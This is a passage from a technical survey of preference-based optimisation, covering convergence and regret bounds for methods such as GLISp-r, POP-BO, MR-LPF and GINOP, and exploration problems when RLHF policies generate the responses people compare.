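Previtali, Ferramosca and colleagues (2022), in *A unified surrogate-based scheme for black-box and preference-based optimization*, describe a revision called GLISp-r. It rescales both parts of the score to run from about 0 to 1, so exploration no longer fades, and combines them with a weight w:

score = w × (rescaled R̂) + (1 − w) × (rescaled z)

The weight w cycles through 0.95, 0.7, 0.35 and 0, moving to the next value each time a challenger fails to win. At w = 0, the learner ignores the model's predictions and tests the point with the largest exploration bonus. On the two-hill line with positions 1, 2 and 3 tested, that point is position 10.

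Previtali and colleagues prove that this kind of search converges to the global optimum. The proof first uses a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu to show that a continuous reward can represent the person's preferences. The theorem requires that the person can compare any two options, that their comparisons are consistent, and that their preferences don't jump between nearly identical options.

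The proof then uses a general theorem about global search. A method converges to the global optimum of every continuous reward on a closed, bounded region if and only if its tested points eventually come arbitrarily close to every point in the region. If the tested points left a gap, the reward could be highest inside it without affecting any answer.

The last step is to show that exploration with w = 0 leaves no gaps. The published argument for this step is incomplete. It relies on the fact that exploration never tests the same point twice, but a sequence can avoid repeats and still leave gaps. For example, the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on never repeats a point, yet it leaves everything between 1/2 and 1 untested.

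A rule that always tests the point farthest from its nearest tested neighbour will eventually test points arbitrarily close to every point in a bounded region. If a gap of radius r remained forever, every new test point would be at least r away from all earlier ones, but a bounded region has room for only finitely many such points.

The bonus z follows a different rule. It is largest where Σ 1/distance² is smallest, and with four or more settings this always sends exploration to the edge of the region. The second derivatives of that sum, added over all d settings, equal (8 − 2d) × Σ 1/distance⁴. At a minimum inside the region, this total would have to be zero or positive, but it is negative for d above 4. For d = 4 it is zero everywhere, and such a function has no minimum inside a region unless it is constant. The steps with other weights may still test the interior, but the proof doesn't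 show that they fill it.

The cycle also reaches w = 0 only after challengers fail, so exploration would be postponed forever if challengers kept winning by ever smaller amounts. A designer could fix both problems by using the farthest-point rule, which the general scheme permits, and forcing an exploration step at regular intervals.

Previtali and colleagues compared GLISp with GLISp-r on the Adjiman function, a standard test function of two variables. Its global minimum is −2.02, and it has a local minimum of about −1.0 on the edge of the region. Each of 100 runs started from 8 tested points and ended at 70, which takes 69 comparisons. The median GLISp run reached the global minimum slightly faster, but GLISp could get stuck at a local minimum. GLISp-r reached the global minimum in all 100 runs.

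With no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. The test also used a simulated person who made no mistakes. Because GLISp-r changes both the scaling and the weights, the test doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The theorem only concerns convergence in the limit, so a designer can't use it to plan how many questions to ask. Previtali and colleagues say that it gives no convergence rate, and that using only w = 0 amounts to exhaustive search.

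### The price of searching everywhere

The time needed to search a grid exhaustively grows exponentially with the number of settings. With 100 values for each setting, two settings give 10,000 points and six give 10¹². A person who makes no mistakes can find the best point by comparing each new point with the best so far, which takes one comparison fewer than there are points. At ten seconds per comparison, that is about 28 hours for two settings and more than 300,000 years for six.

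Smoothness reduces the number of comparisons needed, because each answer also gives information about neighbouring points. Chang and colleagues' second method divides the region into small cubes and approximates the reward in each by a polynomial. It finds a good point in every cube, then runs tournaments between these points to eliminate inferior cubes. With a million comparisons, six settings and bounds on the first and second derivatives, it divides the range of each setting into four parts, which gives 4,096 cubes.

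If all derivatives up to order k are bounded, the cumulative regret grows like T^((k+d)/(2k+d)), apart from logarithmic factors. A lower bound grows at the same rate, so no method can avoid the dependence on the dimension d for all such rewards. The table shows the factor by which the number of comparisons must grow to halve the average shortfall, according to these bounds for large T.

| Settings | Strongly concave reward | Smooth reward with several hills, k = 2 |
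|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 32 |
| 10 | 4 | 128 |
| 30 | 4 | 131,072 |

Searching a smoother reward takes fewer comparisons. With six settings and k = 4, halving the shortfall takes about 11 times as many comparisons, rather than 32 times as many. The kernel models used in many practical methods assume still more structure. But when a robot policy has dozens of settings and a person will answer only a few hundred questions, a guarantee that holds for every smooth reward is unattainable.

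### Searching locally on purpose

In *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026) give up global search when there are many settings. They also want to avoid testing bad behaviours, since a poor controller can be costly to try on a real machine. Their methods model the reward with a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point, and use it to improve the current behaviour step by step.

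GIPBO chooses comparisons expected to reduce uncertainty about the gradient at the current point. After d comparisons, it takes a step of fixed length along the estimated gradient, without checking whether the new point is better. PrefSQP compares the current point with d random neighbours. It estimates both the gradient and the curvature, then searches along a direction computed from these estimates.

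TuRPBO limits challengers to a box around the current best point. The box grows after several wins in a row and shrinks after several losses. On the two-hill line, the learner has a chance of finding the higher hill if the box reaches beyond position 6, but not if it has already shrunk around position 2.

The number of comparisons needed for a local step is proportional to d, whereas the size of the grid grows exponentially with d. With 10d comparisons, GIPBO can take about ten steps, whether there are six settings or sixty.

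Menn and colleagues tested these methods against global ones, including GLISp and qEUBO, with simulated noisy comparisons. The first tests used random functions of 8 to 96 variables. Local methods did best when there were many variables and the function changed over short distances. On very smooth functions their advantage was smaller, and with only two starting points they could get trapped at poor local optima and do worse than global methods. TuRPBO was the most reliable local method because its initial box is wide enough for the search to escape a bad starting point.

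On standard test functions with 6, 16, 32 and 64 variables, the advantage of local methods grew with the number of variables and the function's complexity. It was clearest in cumulative performance, which adds up the quality of everything tried. PrefSQP consistently outperformed GIPBO, so estimating curvature helped even though the model's posterior was only approximate.

With 32 variables, a GIPBO run took more than four hours of computing time on average, compared with about nine minutes for TuRPBO or PrefSQP and 20 seconds for GLISp. A version of GIPBO that compares random neighbours took 12 seconds.

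The last tests tuned walking policies for two simulated robots, Hopper (d = 33 settings) and Walker2D (d = 102). Each run began with 5d random policies, and every method then started from the best of these and ran for 10d further iterations. Walker2D runs therefore used 510 random policies and 1,020 iterations. TuRPBO found the best final policy for both robots. GLISp's final policies were competitive, but its cumulative performance was much worse because it tried many poor policies.

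The purely local methods were less reliable without the random policies at the start. They suit a designer who already has a reasonable controller and wants to improve it. Menn and colleagues suggest using a global search to find a promising region, then a local search to refine it. They haven't yet tested the local methods with real people, who may answer less consistently and be unable to tell neighbouring behaviours apart.

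## Smooth rewards: bounds on reaching the global optimum

To guarantee a global optimum, a learner has to rule out behaviours that nobody has tested. Knowing how smooth the reward is makes this possible, because each comparison then also limits what the rewards of similar behaviours could be.

A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two behaviours are. The squared exponential kernel, a common choice, is exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between the behaviours divided by a constant called the length scale. It equals 1 for identical behaviours and approaches 0 for distant ones. The proofs below assume that the reward belongs to the family of functions built from a known kernel, and that its norm, a measure of how large and how changeable it is, is at most B. It follows that

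|R(x) − R(x′)| ≤ B √(2 − 2k(x, x′))

Two behaviours a tenth of a length scale apart can therefore differ in reward by at most 0.1B, and two half a length scale apart by at most 0.48B. If a behaviour is clearly worse than the current best, the learner can discard its close neighbours without testing them. A Gaussian process uses the same kernel but treats the reward as random, and the kernel gives the covariance between the rewards of any two behaviours.

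### Testing whatever could still be best

Suppose the learner has a confidence interval for how much better each behaviour is than the current one. Behaviour X is better by 0.5 ± 0.2, Y by 0.1 ± 0.9 and Z by −1 ± 0.5. An optimistic rule tests the behaviour with the highest upper limit, which is Y at 1.0, ahead of X at 0.7. It never needs to test Z, which is worse than the current behaviour even at its upper limit of −0.5. If Y does badly enough that its upper limit falls below X's, the rule tests X next.

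If all the intervals are correct, the behaviour this rule chooses falls short of the best possible behaviour by at most the width of its own interval. This is because its upper limit is at least as high as the best behaviour's upper limit, which is at least the best behaviour's true reward. The learner can keep choosing badly only while the intervals of its choices are wide, and testing narrows them. GLISp's exploration bonus has a similar purpose, but the designer sets its size by hand, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

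The total regret then depends on how quickly the intervals narrow. The usual measure of this is the maximum information gain,

Γ(T) = max ½ ln det(I + K/λ)

where K contains the kernel similarities between T comparisons, λ is a positive constant and the maximum is over every possible choice of T comparisons. Γ(T) is the most that T noisy numerical measurements of reward differences could reveal about a reward drawn from the Gaussian process.

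Γ(T) depends only on the kernel, the set of behaviours, λ and T, so a designer can study it before anyone has answered a question. Despite its name, it is different from the information gain of a query, which depends on the answers so far and which the learner tries to make high. A low Γ(T) is better, because it means that little is left to learn about the reward after a few measurements. With λ = 1, measuring one quantity of unit variance a hundred times gives ½ ln 101 ≈ 2.3, while measuring a hundred unrelated quantities of unit variance once each gives 50 ln 2 ≈ 34.7.

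For a linear reward with d features, Γ(T) grows like d ln T. For the squared exponential kernel, it grows like (ln T)^(d+1), where d is the number of settings. The Matérn kernels allow rougher rewards, and their Γ(T) grows like T^(d/(2ν+d)), apart from logarithms. The parameter ν is higher for smoother rewards. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) explains that Γ(T) enters regret bounds because it limits the sum of the model's variances at the tested points. When the learner can measure rewards directly, the best known regret bounds grow like √(Γ(T)T).

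### POP-BO

*Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave the first bound of this kind on the total regret from comparisons. Its method, POP-BO, finds the reward with norm at most B that makes the answers most probable, then keeps every allowed reward whose log-likelihood is within β of that best fit. For each behaviour, it computes the largest advantage over the last tested behaviour under any of the kept rewards. It asks the person to compare the behaviour with the largest such advantage to the last one tested, then updates the set.

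Using the last behaviour as the reference saves effort when behaviours are slow or difficult to try. For example, someone helping to tune a room's heating remembers the previous temperature, so each question requires only one new setting.

The regret is of order √(βΓ(T)T). The threshold β has to grow like √(T ln N), where N is the number of functions needed to approximate every allowed reward closely. For these kernels, ln N grows roughly like Γ(T), so β grows roughly like √(Γ(T)T) and the regret roughly like (Γ(T)T)^(3/4).

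The theorem's threshold is too high for short sessions. After t answers it is at least √(32tB² ln(π²t²/(6δ))), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. But two allowed rewards can differ in log-likelihood by at most 2Bt, because no reward difference exceeds 2B. For δ = 0.05, the threshold exceeds 2Bt for the first hundred or so answers. During that period, the learner keeps every allowed reward and chooses its questions without regard to the answers. A session of 30 questions is useful only with a much lower threshold, which the theorem doesn't cover.

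In simulations, Xu and colleagues compared POP-BO with three other methods on seven standard test functions, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. After 30 steps, POP-BO had the smallest average shortfall on six of them. On the Branin function, its shortfall was 0.31, compared with 0.71 for qEUBO, the next best method. The exception was Bukin, where qEUBO's shortfall was 0.59 and POP-BO's was 0.92. On three functions with many local optima, POP-BO's average shortfall was between 1.2 and 1.8, so 30 steps were far too few to find the global optimum reliably.

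Another test used 30 rewards drawn from a Gaussian process. The cumulative regret of qEUBO was more than 2.5 times that of POP-BO, although qEUBO's final recommendations were slightly better. POP-BO's convergence theorem covers a rule that recommends the tested behaviour with the least uncertainty about its comparison. When POP-BO instead recommended the highest point of the fitted reward, it converged faster than qEUBO, but the theorem does not cover this rule. Another method got stuck in a local optimum because it treated every noisy answer as certainly correct.

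All these bounds assume that the designer knows the kernel, including its length scale. If the true reward changes over shorter distances than the kernel allows, the learner may rule out the best behaviour after testing a similar one. Xu and colleagues suggest doubling B whenever the fit is implausibly poor, which helps when the norm is unknown. Menn and colleagues object that POP-BO chooses its kernel settings using direct reward measurements, which aren't available when a person only compares behaviours.

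### Removing the losers in rounds

*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) reduces the regret to the order of √(Γ(T)T), the same order as with direct measurements. Its method, MR-LPF, starts with a finite list of behaviours and removes the poor ones in rounds. The first round has √T questions, and each later round has √(T × the previous round's length), until all T questions have been used. For T = 10,000, the rounds have 100, 1,000, 3,163, 5,625 and the remaining 112 questions.

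Within a round, the learner always asks about the pair of remaining behaviours whose comparison is most uncertain. At the end of the round, it fits the reward to that round's answers. It then removes any behaviour whose probability of being preferred to some other remaining behaviour has an upper confidence limit below one half.

This improves the bound. The uncertainty of a pair depends on which pairs the person has compared, not on the answers given, so the choice of questions within a round is independent of that round's answers. The proof can therefore use confidence intervals that are narrower by a factor of about √Γ(T). Zhao and Jun repeated all their questions to get the same kind of independence.

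The other improvement removes the factor 1/κ from the rate, where κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p). This factor made the linear bounds very large when some answers were nearly certain. If the first round is long enough, the remaining behaviours are so close that the person would prefer any one to any other with probability between 1/4 and 3/4. From then on, p(1 − p) is at least 3/16, so the rate no longer depends on κ.

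But the theorem only applies if T is at least a constant T₀, which makes the first round long enough and depends on κ. For a list of 100 behaviours with B = 1, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, rewards differ by at most 2 and 1/κ is at most 9.5. With 1/κ = 9.5, T₀ is above 100 million questions even if Γ were only 1 for the first round. T₀ also grows roughly like 1/κ⁴, so nearly certain answers still delay the point at which the guarantee applies, although they no longer affect the rate.

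The experiments used far fewer questions than that, and MR-LPF still had lower average regret than an earlier method, MaxMinLCB, on every problem. One problem used Yelp reviews, with 275 restaurants and 20 users, and took the users' ratings as their true rewards. The input for each restaurant was 32 numbers computed from the text of its reviews. MR-LPF's regret was high in the early rounds, when it was exploring, and dropped sharply at the end of each round, when the method removed the losing options. That pattern is better suited to simulation than to settings where a person has to live with every behaviour tried.

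### How the rates compare

Pásztor and colleagues proposed MaxMinLCB in 2024. Kayal and colleagues give its rate as Γ(T)√T/κ² in the notation used here. If rewards differ by up to 10, 1/κ² alone is about 485 million.

The dependence on Γ(T) matters most for Matérn kernels. Write Γ(T) as T^a, with a = d/(2ν + d) and logarithms left out. The three rates become:

- POP-BO: (Γ(T)T)^(3/4) = T^(3(1+a)/4), which grows more slowly than T only if a < 1/3, or d < ν.
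- MaxMinLCB: Γ(T)√T = T^(a+1/2), which requires a < 1/2, or d < 2ν.
- MR-LPF: √(Γ(T)T) = T^((1+a)/2), which requires only a < 1, and this is true for every d.

A bound that grows at least as fast as T doesn't show that the average shortfall ever falls. For ν = 2.5, a common choice, the POP-BO bound grows more slowly than T only if d < 2.5, and the MaxMinLCB bound only if d < 5. The table shows the power of T in each bound.

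| Settings (d) | POP-BO | MaxMinLCB | MR-LPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 0.83 |

POP-BO's bound is therefore useful for at most two settings, and MaxMinLCB's for at most four. The Matérn theorem that Xu and colleagues actually state is weaker still, because it uses an older, larger estimate of Γ(T) and a looser count of the functions N. At ν = 2.5 it covers only one setting, where its regret bound grows like T^0.993.

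The MR-LPF bound is useful for any number of settings, but progress slows as the number grows. Halving the average shortfall takes 2^(2+d/ν) times as many questions, which is 21 times as many for six settings, 64 for ten and about 16,000 for thirty. Chang and colleagues' bound for smooth rewards uses the same formula, with the number of bounded derivatives in place of ν. A Matérn kernel therefore doesn't remove the exponential dependence on the number of settings.

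With the squared exponential kernel, halving the shortfall takes only about four times as many questions once T is large enough. But with six settings, (ln T)^7 is larger than T until T reaches about two billion so, ignoring constants, the bound is useless before then.

The Matérn rate probably can't be improved much. An earlier lower bound shows that, with direct measurements and Gaussian noise, getting within ε of the best reward takes at least on the order of 1/ε^(2+d/ν) measurements, and MR-LPF needs about as many comparisons. A comparison should be no more informative than two measurements, since anyone with both numbers could see which was higher. Kayal and colleagues call this argument informal because the logistic model corresponds to noise that is not Gaussian.

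A newer method, GINOP, avoids both the finite list and the minimum number of questions. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, choose the pair with the highest total of two estimated rewards plus the uncertainty about their difference. Two identical behaviours have no such uncertainty, which discourages the learner from comparing a behaviour with itself early on. With a kernel, the regret is of order

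Γ(T)√T + Γ(T)³/κ

apart from logarithms. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that comparisons are statistically as efficient as direct measurements. Their bound supports this for linear rewards, where it matches the known lower bound of order d√T for large T. For kernels, its first term is larger than the MR-LPF rate by a factor of √Γ(T). The second term also matters for Matérn kernels, because it grows more slowly than T only if d < ν. At ν = 2.5, the whole bound is therefore useful for at most two settings, like POP-BO's.

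An experiment compared the kernel methods on a one-dimensional function with several local optima, using 30 evenly spaced behaviours and 2,000 rounds. Averaged over 20 trials, GINOP had clearly lower regret than POP-BO and MaxMinLCB, and about the same regret as MR-LPF. This fits the theory, since GINOP and MR-LPF are the two methods whose bounds don't have 1/κ in the leading term.

### qEUBO and the knowledge gradient

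Common methods choose questions for their immediate value and don't compute an optimistic upper limit. qEUBO scores a set of behaviours by the expected reward of the best one in it, which equals EUS when the person never chooses wrongly. According to Xu and colleagues, the 2023 qEUBO paper proves a convergence rate when the set of available behaviours is finite.

For a continuous range of settings, a designer could apply this result to a grid. If every behaviour is within a tenth of a length scale of a grid point, the best grid point has a reward at most 0.1B below that of the best behaviour.

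The knowledge gradient is the name in Bayesian optimisation for EVOI, the expected improvement in the final decision. Computing it for a comparison seemed to require an approximation, because the posterior is no longer Gaussian after the answer. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, found an exact formula. They use a probit choice model, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution Φ. If the person prefers x₁ to x₂, the expected reward of any behaviour x becomes

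μ(x) + [φ(τ)/Φ(τ)] × Cov[R(x), D] / √(Var[D] + 1)

where μ(x) is its expected reward before the answer, D = R(x₁) − R(x₂), τ is the mean of D divided by √(Var[D] + 1), and φ is the normal density. The person's answer therefore raises the expected reward of every behaviour whose reward is positively correlated with D. With the matching formula for the opposite answer, the learner can compute EVOI directly.

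For example, suppose there are only two behaviours, whose rewards are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Then D has mean 0 and variance 2, φ(0)/Φ(0) is 0.80, and the winner's expected reward rises from 0 to 0.80/√3 = 0.46, so the knowledge gradient is 0.46. The qEUBO score for the same pair is 0.56, because it assumes that the person always picks the better one. The score is therefore higher than the knowledge gradient in this example, although Wu and Gardner describe it as a lower bound on the knowledge gradient when answers are noisy.

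The formula is exact only for the Gaussian process that the learner starts from, and that process only approximates the posterior after the earlier answers. Wu and Gardner give no regret bound for the method, but they tested it on six functions with two to seven variables, averaging over 20 runs of 100 questions after an initial random set. When simulated people made mistakes in 10% of comparisons among the top 1% of behaviours, the knowledge gradient did better than all the alternatives on five of the six functions, and it was still competitive when the error rate was 30%. A method designed for numerical measurements also did surprisingly well.

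The paper reports one case where the exact score, the knowledge gradient, did worse than the approximate qEUBO score. The test used the two-dimensional Levy function and answers that were never wrong. After 50 questions, the knowledge gradient was 0.0191 below the optimum and qEUBO was 0.0182 below. The knowledge gradient still assumed noisy answers, so it avoided comparing behaviours that were close together, while qEUBO concentrated both options near the estimated best. The difference is very small and comes from one illustrative run, but it shows that an exact calculation can do worse than an approximation if the assumed noise level is wrong.

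### The search inside every round

The main objection to these guarantees is that they assume the learner finds the global maximum of its score in every round. That score usually has many local maxima, so the proofs seem to replace one global search with a series of them.

These searches use computing time but require no answers from the person. In POP-BO, finding the kept reward that gives a fixed behaviour x the largest advantage is a convex problem, so that step cannot get stuck in a local optimum. The search over x is not convex. For that search, Xu and colleagues suggest a grid when there are few settings and a general-purpose solver with several random starts when there are more.

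In the optimistic argument, if an incomplete search chooses a behaviour whose upper limit is η below the highest one, that behaviour's shortfall can exceed the width of its interval by up to η. An error of 0.05 in every round can therefore raise the average shortfall by as much as 0.05, however many questions the person answers. Reaching a local optimum does not limit η, just as it does not limit the fraction β in greedy querying.

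In MR-LPF, missing the most uncertain pair doesn't by itself make the learner discard the best behaviour, because the elimination test uses each pair's own uncertainty. But the theorem then no longer bounds how poor the surviving behaviours can be or justifies the narrower intervals used after the first round.

For POP-BO, smoothness can provide the missing check on η. Each kept reward changes by at most 0.1B over a tenth of a length scale, so the highest advantage that any of them allows also changes by at most 0.1B. A grid with a point within a tenth of a length scale of every behaviour therefore finds the maximum to within 0.1B. If each setting's range is ten length scales wide, a square grid needs 50 points for one setting, 5,000 for two and about 3.4 trillion for six. The guarantee is achievable for one or two settings, but the computing time grows exponentially as settings are added.

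Most of the experiments avoid this difficulty because they have few enough pairs for a computer to score them all. Ben Yahmed and colleagues' list of 30 behaviours has 435 pairs, and the 275 restaurants have 37,675. Xu and colleagues, however, also tested POP-BO on ten rewards with twelve settings, using the solver with random starts. Each step took 18 seconds on average on a personal computer, and over 100 steps the cumulative regret grew more slowly than the number of steps. The regret theorem doesn't cover these runs, because the solver isn't guaranteed to find the global maximum, but they show that an incomplete search can still work well.

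Menn and colleagues' tests suggest that this is not enough for rougher problems with many variables. With ten questions per variable, a qEUBO run took an average of 33 seconds of computing for six variables and about 82 minutes for 64. Despite the extra computing, it did worse than the local methods on these problems. qEUBO was also sensitive to errors when it had to learn the kernel's settings from the answers.

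## When the policy being trained supplies the behaviours compared

In reinforcement learning and language-model training, the behaviours that people compare usually come from the policy being trained. After each round, the learner refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far and uses it to retrain the policy. The new policy then generates the responses or trajectories for the next round.

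### How the loop gets stuck

This loop can stop improving even if every part of it works perfectly. Suppose the starting policy gives X, the best response to a prompt, a probability of 1 in 10,000. The probability that X appears among 2,000 sampled responses is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. If it doesn't appear, nobody compares it with anything. If the reward model can also set X's reward separately from the others, even the best possible fit to the comparisons may give X any value. If that value is below the estimated reward of the common responses, retraining makes X even rarer.

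The learner can only ask about responses it has sampled, so choosing better questions doesn't help. Training can settle at a point where the reward model fits every answer the person has given, the policy is optimal for that reward model, and new samples change neither. Every search has then reached its global optimum, but the person never sees the response they would like most.

Shared features can prevent this. If answers about other responses show that people like short ones, a linear reward model will also give a short X a high reward. But if X is good because of a feature that no sampled response has, the answers contain no information about that feature's weight.

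More samples also help, but it takes about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing X. Seeing X once may not be enough, because a person who values X at 1 more than its rival still picks the rival 27% of the time.

### The penalty for leaving the starting policy

Language-model training usually subtracts a penalty from the average reward. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new policy and the starting policy π₀. The policy that maximises the result is

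π(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward.

Suppose the reward model wrongly scores X 1 point below the common responses. With β = 1, retraining reduces X's probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 27,000. With β = 0.1, it falls to about 1 in 220 million. A strong penalty (large β) therefore keeps X likely enough that later sampling could still produce it.

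But the same penalty limits how often the policy produces X, even after the learner knows its value. If the reward model correctly values X at 1 more than the common responses, the best policy produces X only 0.03% of the time with β = 1, and 69% of the time with β = 0.1. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that the best β reported for InstructGPT was about 0.01 to 0.02. At β = 0.02, if the reward model rates X just 0.2 below the common responses, the best policy produces X once in 220 million responses.

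### What coverage requires

Coverage describes how well the behaviours people have compared represent those the final policy might choose. Let μ(y) be the probability of response y in the data and π(y) its probability under a policy. A standard measure is

C(π) = max over y of π(y) / μ(y)

If the squared error of the estimated reward averages m over the data, it averages at most C(π) × m over the policy's responses, because no response is more than C(π) times as likely under the policy as in the data. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so "error" here means the error in a response's advantage over some benchmark response. If the data come from the starting policy, a policy that always produces X has C = 10,000. The error on X could then be as large as 1 even if the typical error on the data is 0.01.

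Offline training uses a fixed set of comparisons, so the learner can't fill gaps in coverage. If it picks the response with the highest estimated reward, the data must cover every response, because any uncovered one could be badly overrated. A pessimistic rule requires less. Let D(y) be the advantage of y over the benchmark, with a confidence interval from L(y) to U(y), and let the learner pick the response a with the highest lower limit. If all the intervals are correct and b is the best response, then

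D(b) − D(a) ≤ U(b) − L(a) ≤ U(b) − L(b)

The shortfall is at most the width of the best response's interval, so the data need to cover only the best response well. But if they contain nothing like that response, its interval may span the whole range of possible rewards, which would make the bound useless. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observe that relying on diverse offline data only shifts the exploration problem to the people who collect the data.

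### Optimism through a bonus

Online methods can instead act on the upper limit, as the kernel methods in the previous section do. A language model has far too many possible responses to compute a limit for each, so several recent methods add a bonus when they fit the reward. They look for the reward r that maximises

log-likelihood of the answers + α J*(r)

Here J*(r) is the highest penalised reward that any policy could earn under r, minus the average reward of a benchmark policy under r. Without that subtraction, adding a constant to every reward would increase the bonus. The number α sets how much the bonus counts.

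The estimated reward of an unseen response doesn't affect the likelihood, so the bonus can raise it and make the next policy more likely to produce that response. For example, suppose the only possible responses are X and one common response, their rewards differ by at most 5, β is 1 and the benchmark is the starting policy. The bonus is highest when X's reward is 5 higher than the common response's. The next policy then produces X about 1.5% of the time, or about 29 times in 2,000 samples.

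However, the bonus can also create a local optimum in the fit. The log-likelihood is concave in the rewards, but J* is convex, so their sum may have several peaks. In this example, the bonus is 0.014 when X is worth 5 more than the common response, 0 when they are equal and 0.0004 when X is worth 5 less. A search that moves in small steps and starts with X rated slightly below the common response therefore lowers X's reward to the lower limit. The policy then produces X about once in 1.5 million samples.

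*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced XPO, which adds such a bonus to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses the formula for π above to write each reward difference in terms of the policy's probabilities, so it can train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that existing bonuses can fail to produce optimism under the Kullback-Leibler penalty and a wider family of penalties, and derives a condition under which a bonus does produce it.

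### Which responses to compare

The learner can collect the wrong comparisons even when it finds the global optimum of the bonus objective. Li and Yan show this for VPO, a method by Cen and colleagues that samples both responses from the current policy. In Li and Yan's example, response A has a reward of 1, and B and C have rewards of 0. The starting policy produces each response a third of the time, and the benchmark policy mostly produces A.

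With probability 4/9, the first comparison doesn't include A. The bonus is then highest when A has the lowest possible reward and B or C has the highest, because J* subtracts the benchmark's reward. The next policy almost never produces A, so people compare B with C, which gives no information about A. With probability at least 16%, the shortfall stays at 0.5 or more for about exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the range of possible rewards. That is about 11,000 rounds for r_max/β = 10 and 240 million for r_max/β = 20. Sampling pairs from the starting policy would include A in five out of nine comparisons.

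XPO and a similar method, SELM, compare a response from the current policy with one from the starting policy. This can also fail. Suppose the starting policy nearly always produces a response worth 0, and produces two much better responses with probability 1/M each. One of the two is worth 2 more than the other, but both beat the common response, so people's answers don't show which is better.

Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, a shortfall of at least 0.01 can last for up to M or exp(r_max)/2 rounds, whichever is smaller. The shortfall can be much larger than 0.01. With a weak penalty, it is about 1 for a policy that splits evenly between the two good responses.

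Their own method compares a response from the newest policy with one from the policy before it, and also updates the benchmark each round. As the policy improves, so does the opponent. The total shortfall on the penalised objective after T rounds grows at most like

M^β × T^((β+1)/(β+2))

for large T, apart from factors that depend on the number of responses, r_max and log T. Here M is the largest factor by which the starting policy favours a response over one that people clearly prefer. With M = 10,000 and β = 0.02, M^β is only 1.2. Halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many rounds with a very weak penalty, and eight times as many with β = 1.

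But the theorem covers a finite list of responses with no prompts, and treats each response's reward as separate. With 100 responses, r_max = 5 and no penalty, the bound falls below the trivial limit of 5 per round only after about 150 million comparisons, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Language models can produce far more than 100 responses, so a useful guarantee for them needs features shared across responses.

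### When the opponent is too weak

Bounds for XPO and related methods also grow exponentially with the range of rewards, R_max. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this to comparisons whose outcomes are nearly certain. If a mediocre response beats a weak opponent 99% of the time and the best response beats it 99.99% of the time, their rewards differ by 4.6 but their win rates differ by less than one percentage point.

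Chen and colleagues first bound preference regret, the total shortfall in the probability of beating the opponent. They then replace the opponent in stages, training each new policy against the one produced by the previous stage. While the opponent is still weak, each stage improves it by at least a constant amount. After about R_max stages, the opponent is good enough that a small preference regret implies a small reward shortfall.

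Their method, SE-POPO, gets within ε of the best average reward after a number of samples of order

d × R_max⁷ × log(|𝓡|/δ) / ε²

where 𝓡 is a finite set of candidate rewards and d is the number of features. This was the first such bound to grow polynomially with R_max. The seventh power is still large, though. For R_max = 10, it is ten million, while exp(10) is only about 22,000. Ignoring constants and other factors, R_max⁷ is smaller than exp(R_max) only above about 21.

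The proof assumes that 𝓡 contains the true reward, that answer probabilities are linear in the features, and that the penalty is very weak. It also assumes that the learner finds the global optimum of the bonus objective over all allowed policies, which gradient training of a neural network doesn't guarantee. The experiments used a simpler bonus because sampling new responses during each update was too slow. This bonus encourages the policy to make the opponent's responses less likely, but doesn't specify which responses should replace them.

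A bound on preference regret alone is easier to achieve, but it implies less about reward when the opponent is weak. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also measures performance by preference regret.

### Exploring by chance

When a robot policy has a linear reward, the learner could look for the two policies whose reward difference is most uncertain. Finding that pair is intractable even with finitely many states and actions. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues instead draw random reward weights around the current estimate, spreading them more widely where the estimate is less certain. They train the best policy for those weights and compare one of its trajectories with one from the previous policy.

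Suppose the estimated weight on a rarely seen feature is −0.2, and the random draws around it have a standard deviation of 1. About 42% of draws then make the weight positive, and a policy trained on one of these will favour trajectories with that feature unless other features outweigh it. Instead of the optimistic calculation, the proof uses the fact that draws occasionally overrate the best behaviour by enough to make the policy try it.

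With high probability, the total regret after T rounds is of order

√(d³T/κ)

apart from logarithms, where κ is again the smallest possible value of p(1 − p). The theorem assumes a linear reward, logistic answers and a reinforcement-learning routine that can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward weights. The last assumption removes the difficulty with X, because the routine must be able to find a very rare behaviour whenever the drawn weights favour it.

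### Regret and the number of questions

An algorithm can have low regret and still ask people many questions. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' basic method asks one question per round. A second version is designed only to end with a good policy. It doesn't use the estimated weights when it draws new ones, so it may keep testing bad policies, and its regret may grow in proportion to T. It needs about d³/(κε²) questions to end within ε of the best policy, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten features, 1/κ = 4 and ε = 0.1, that is 400,000 questions.

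Another variant collects pairs of trajectories without asking about them until their combined information has grown by a set factor, then uses greedy D-optimal design to choose which pairs to ask about. If that factor is two and the summed features of each trajectory have a length of about 1, a run with ten features and 10,000 rounds needs at most about 100 batches.

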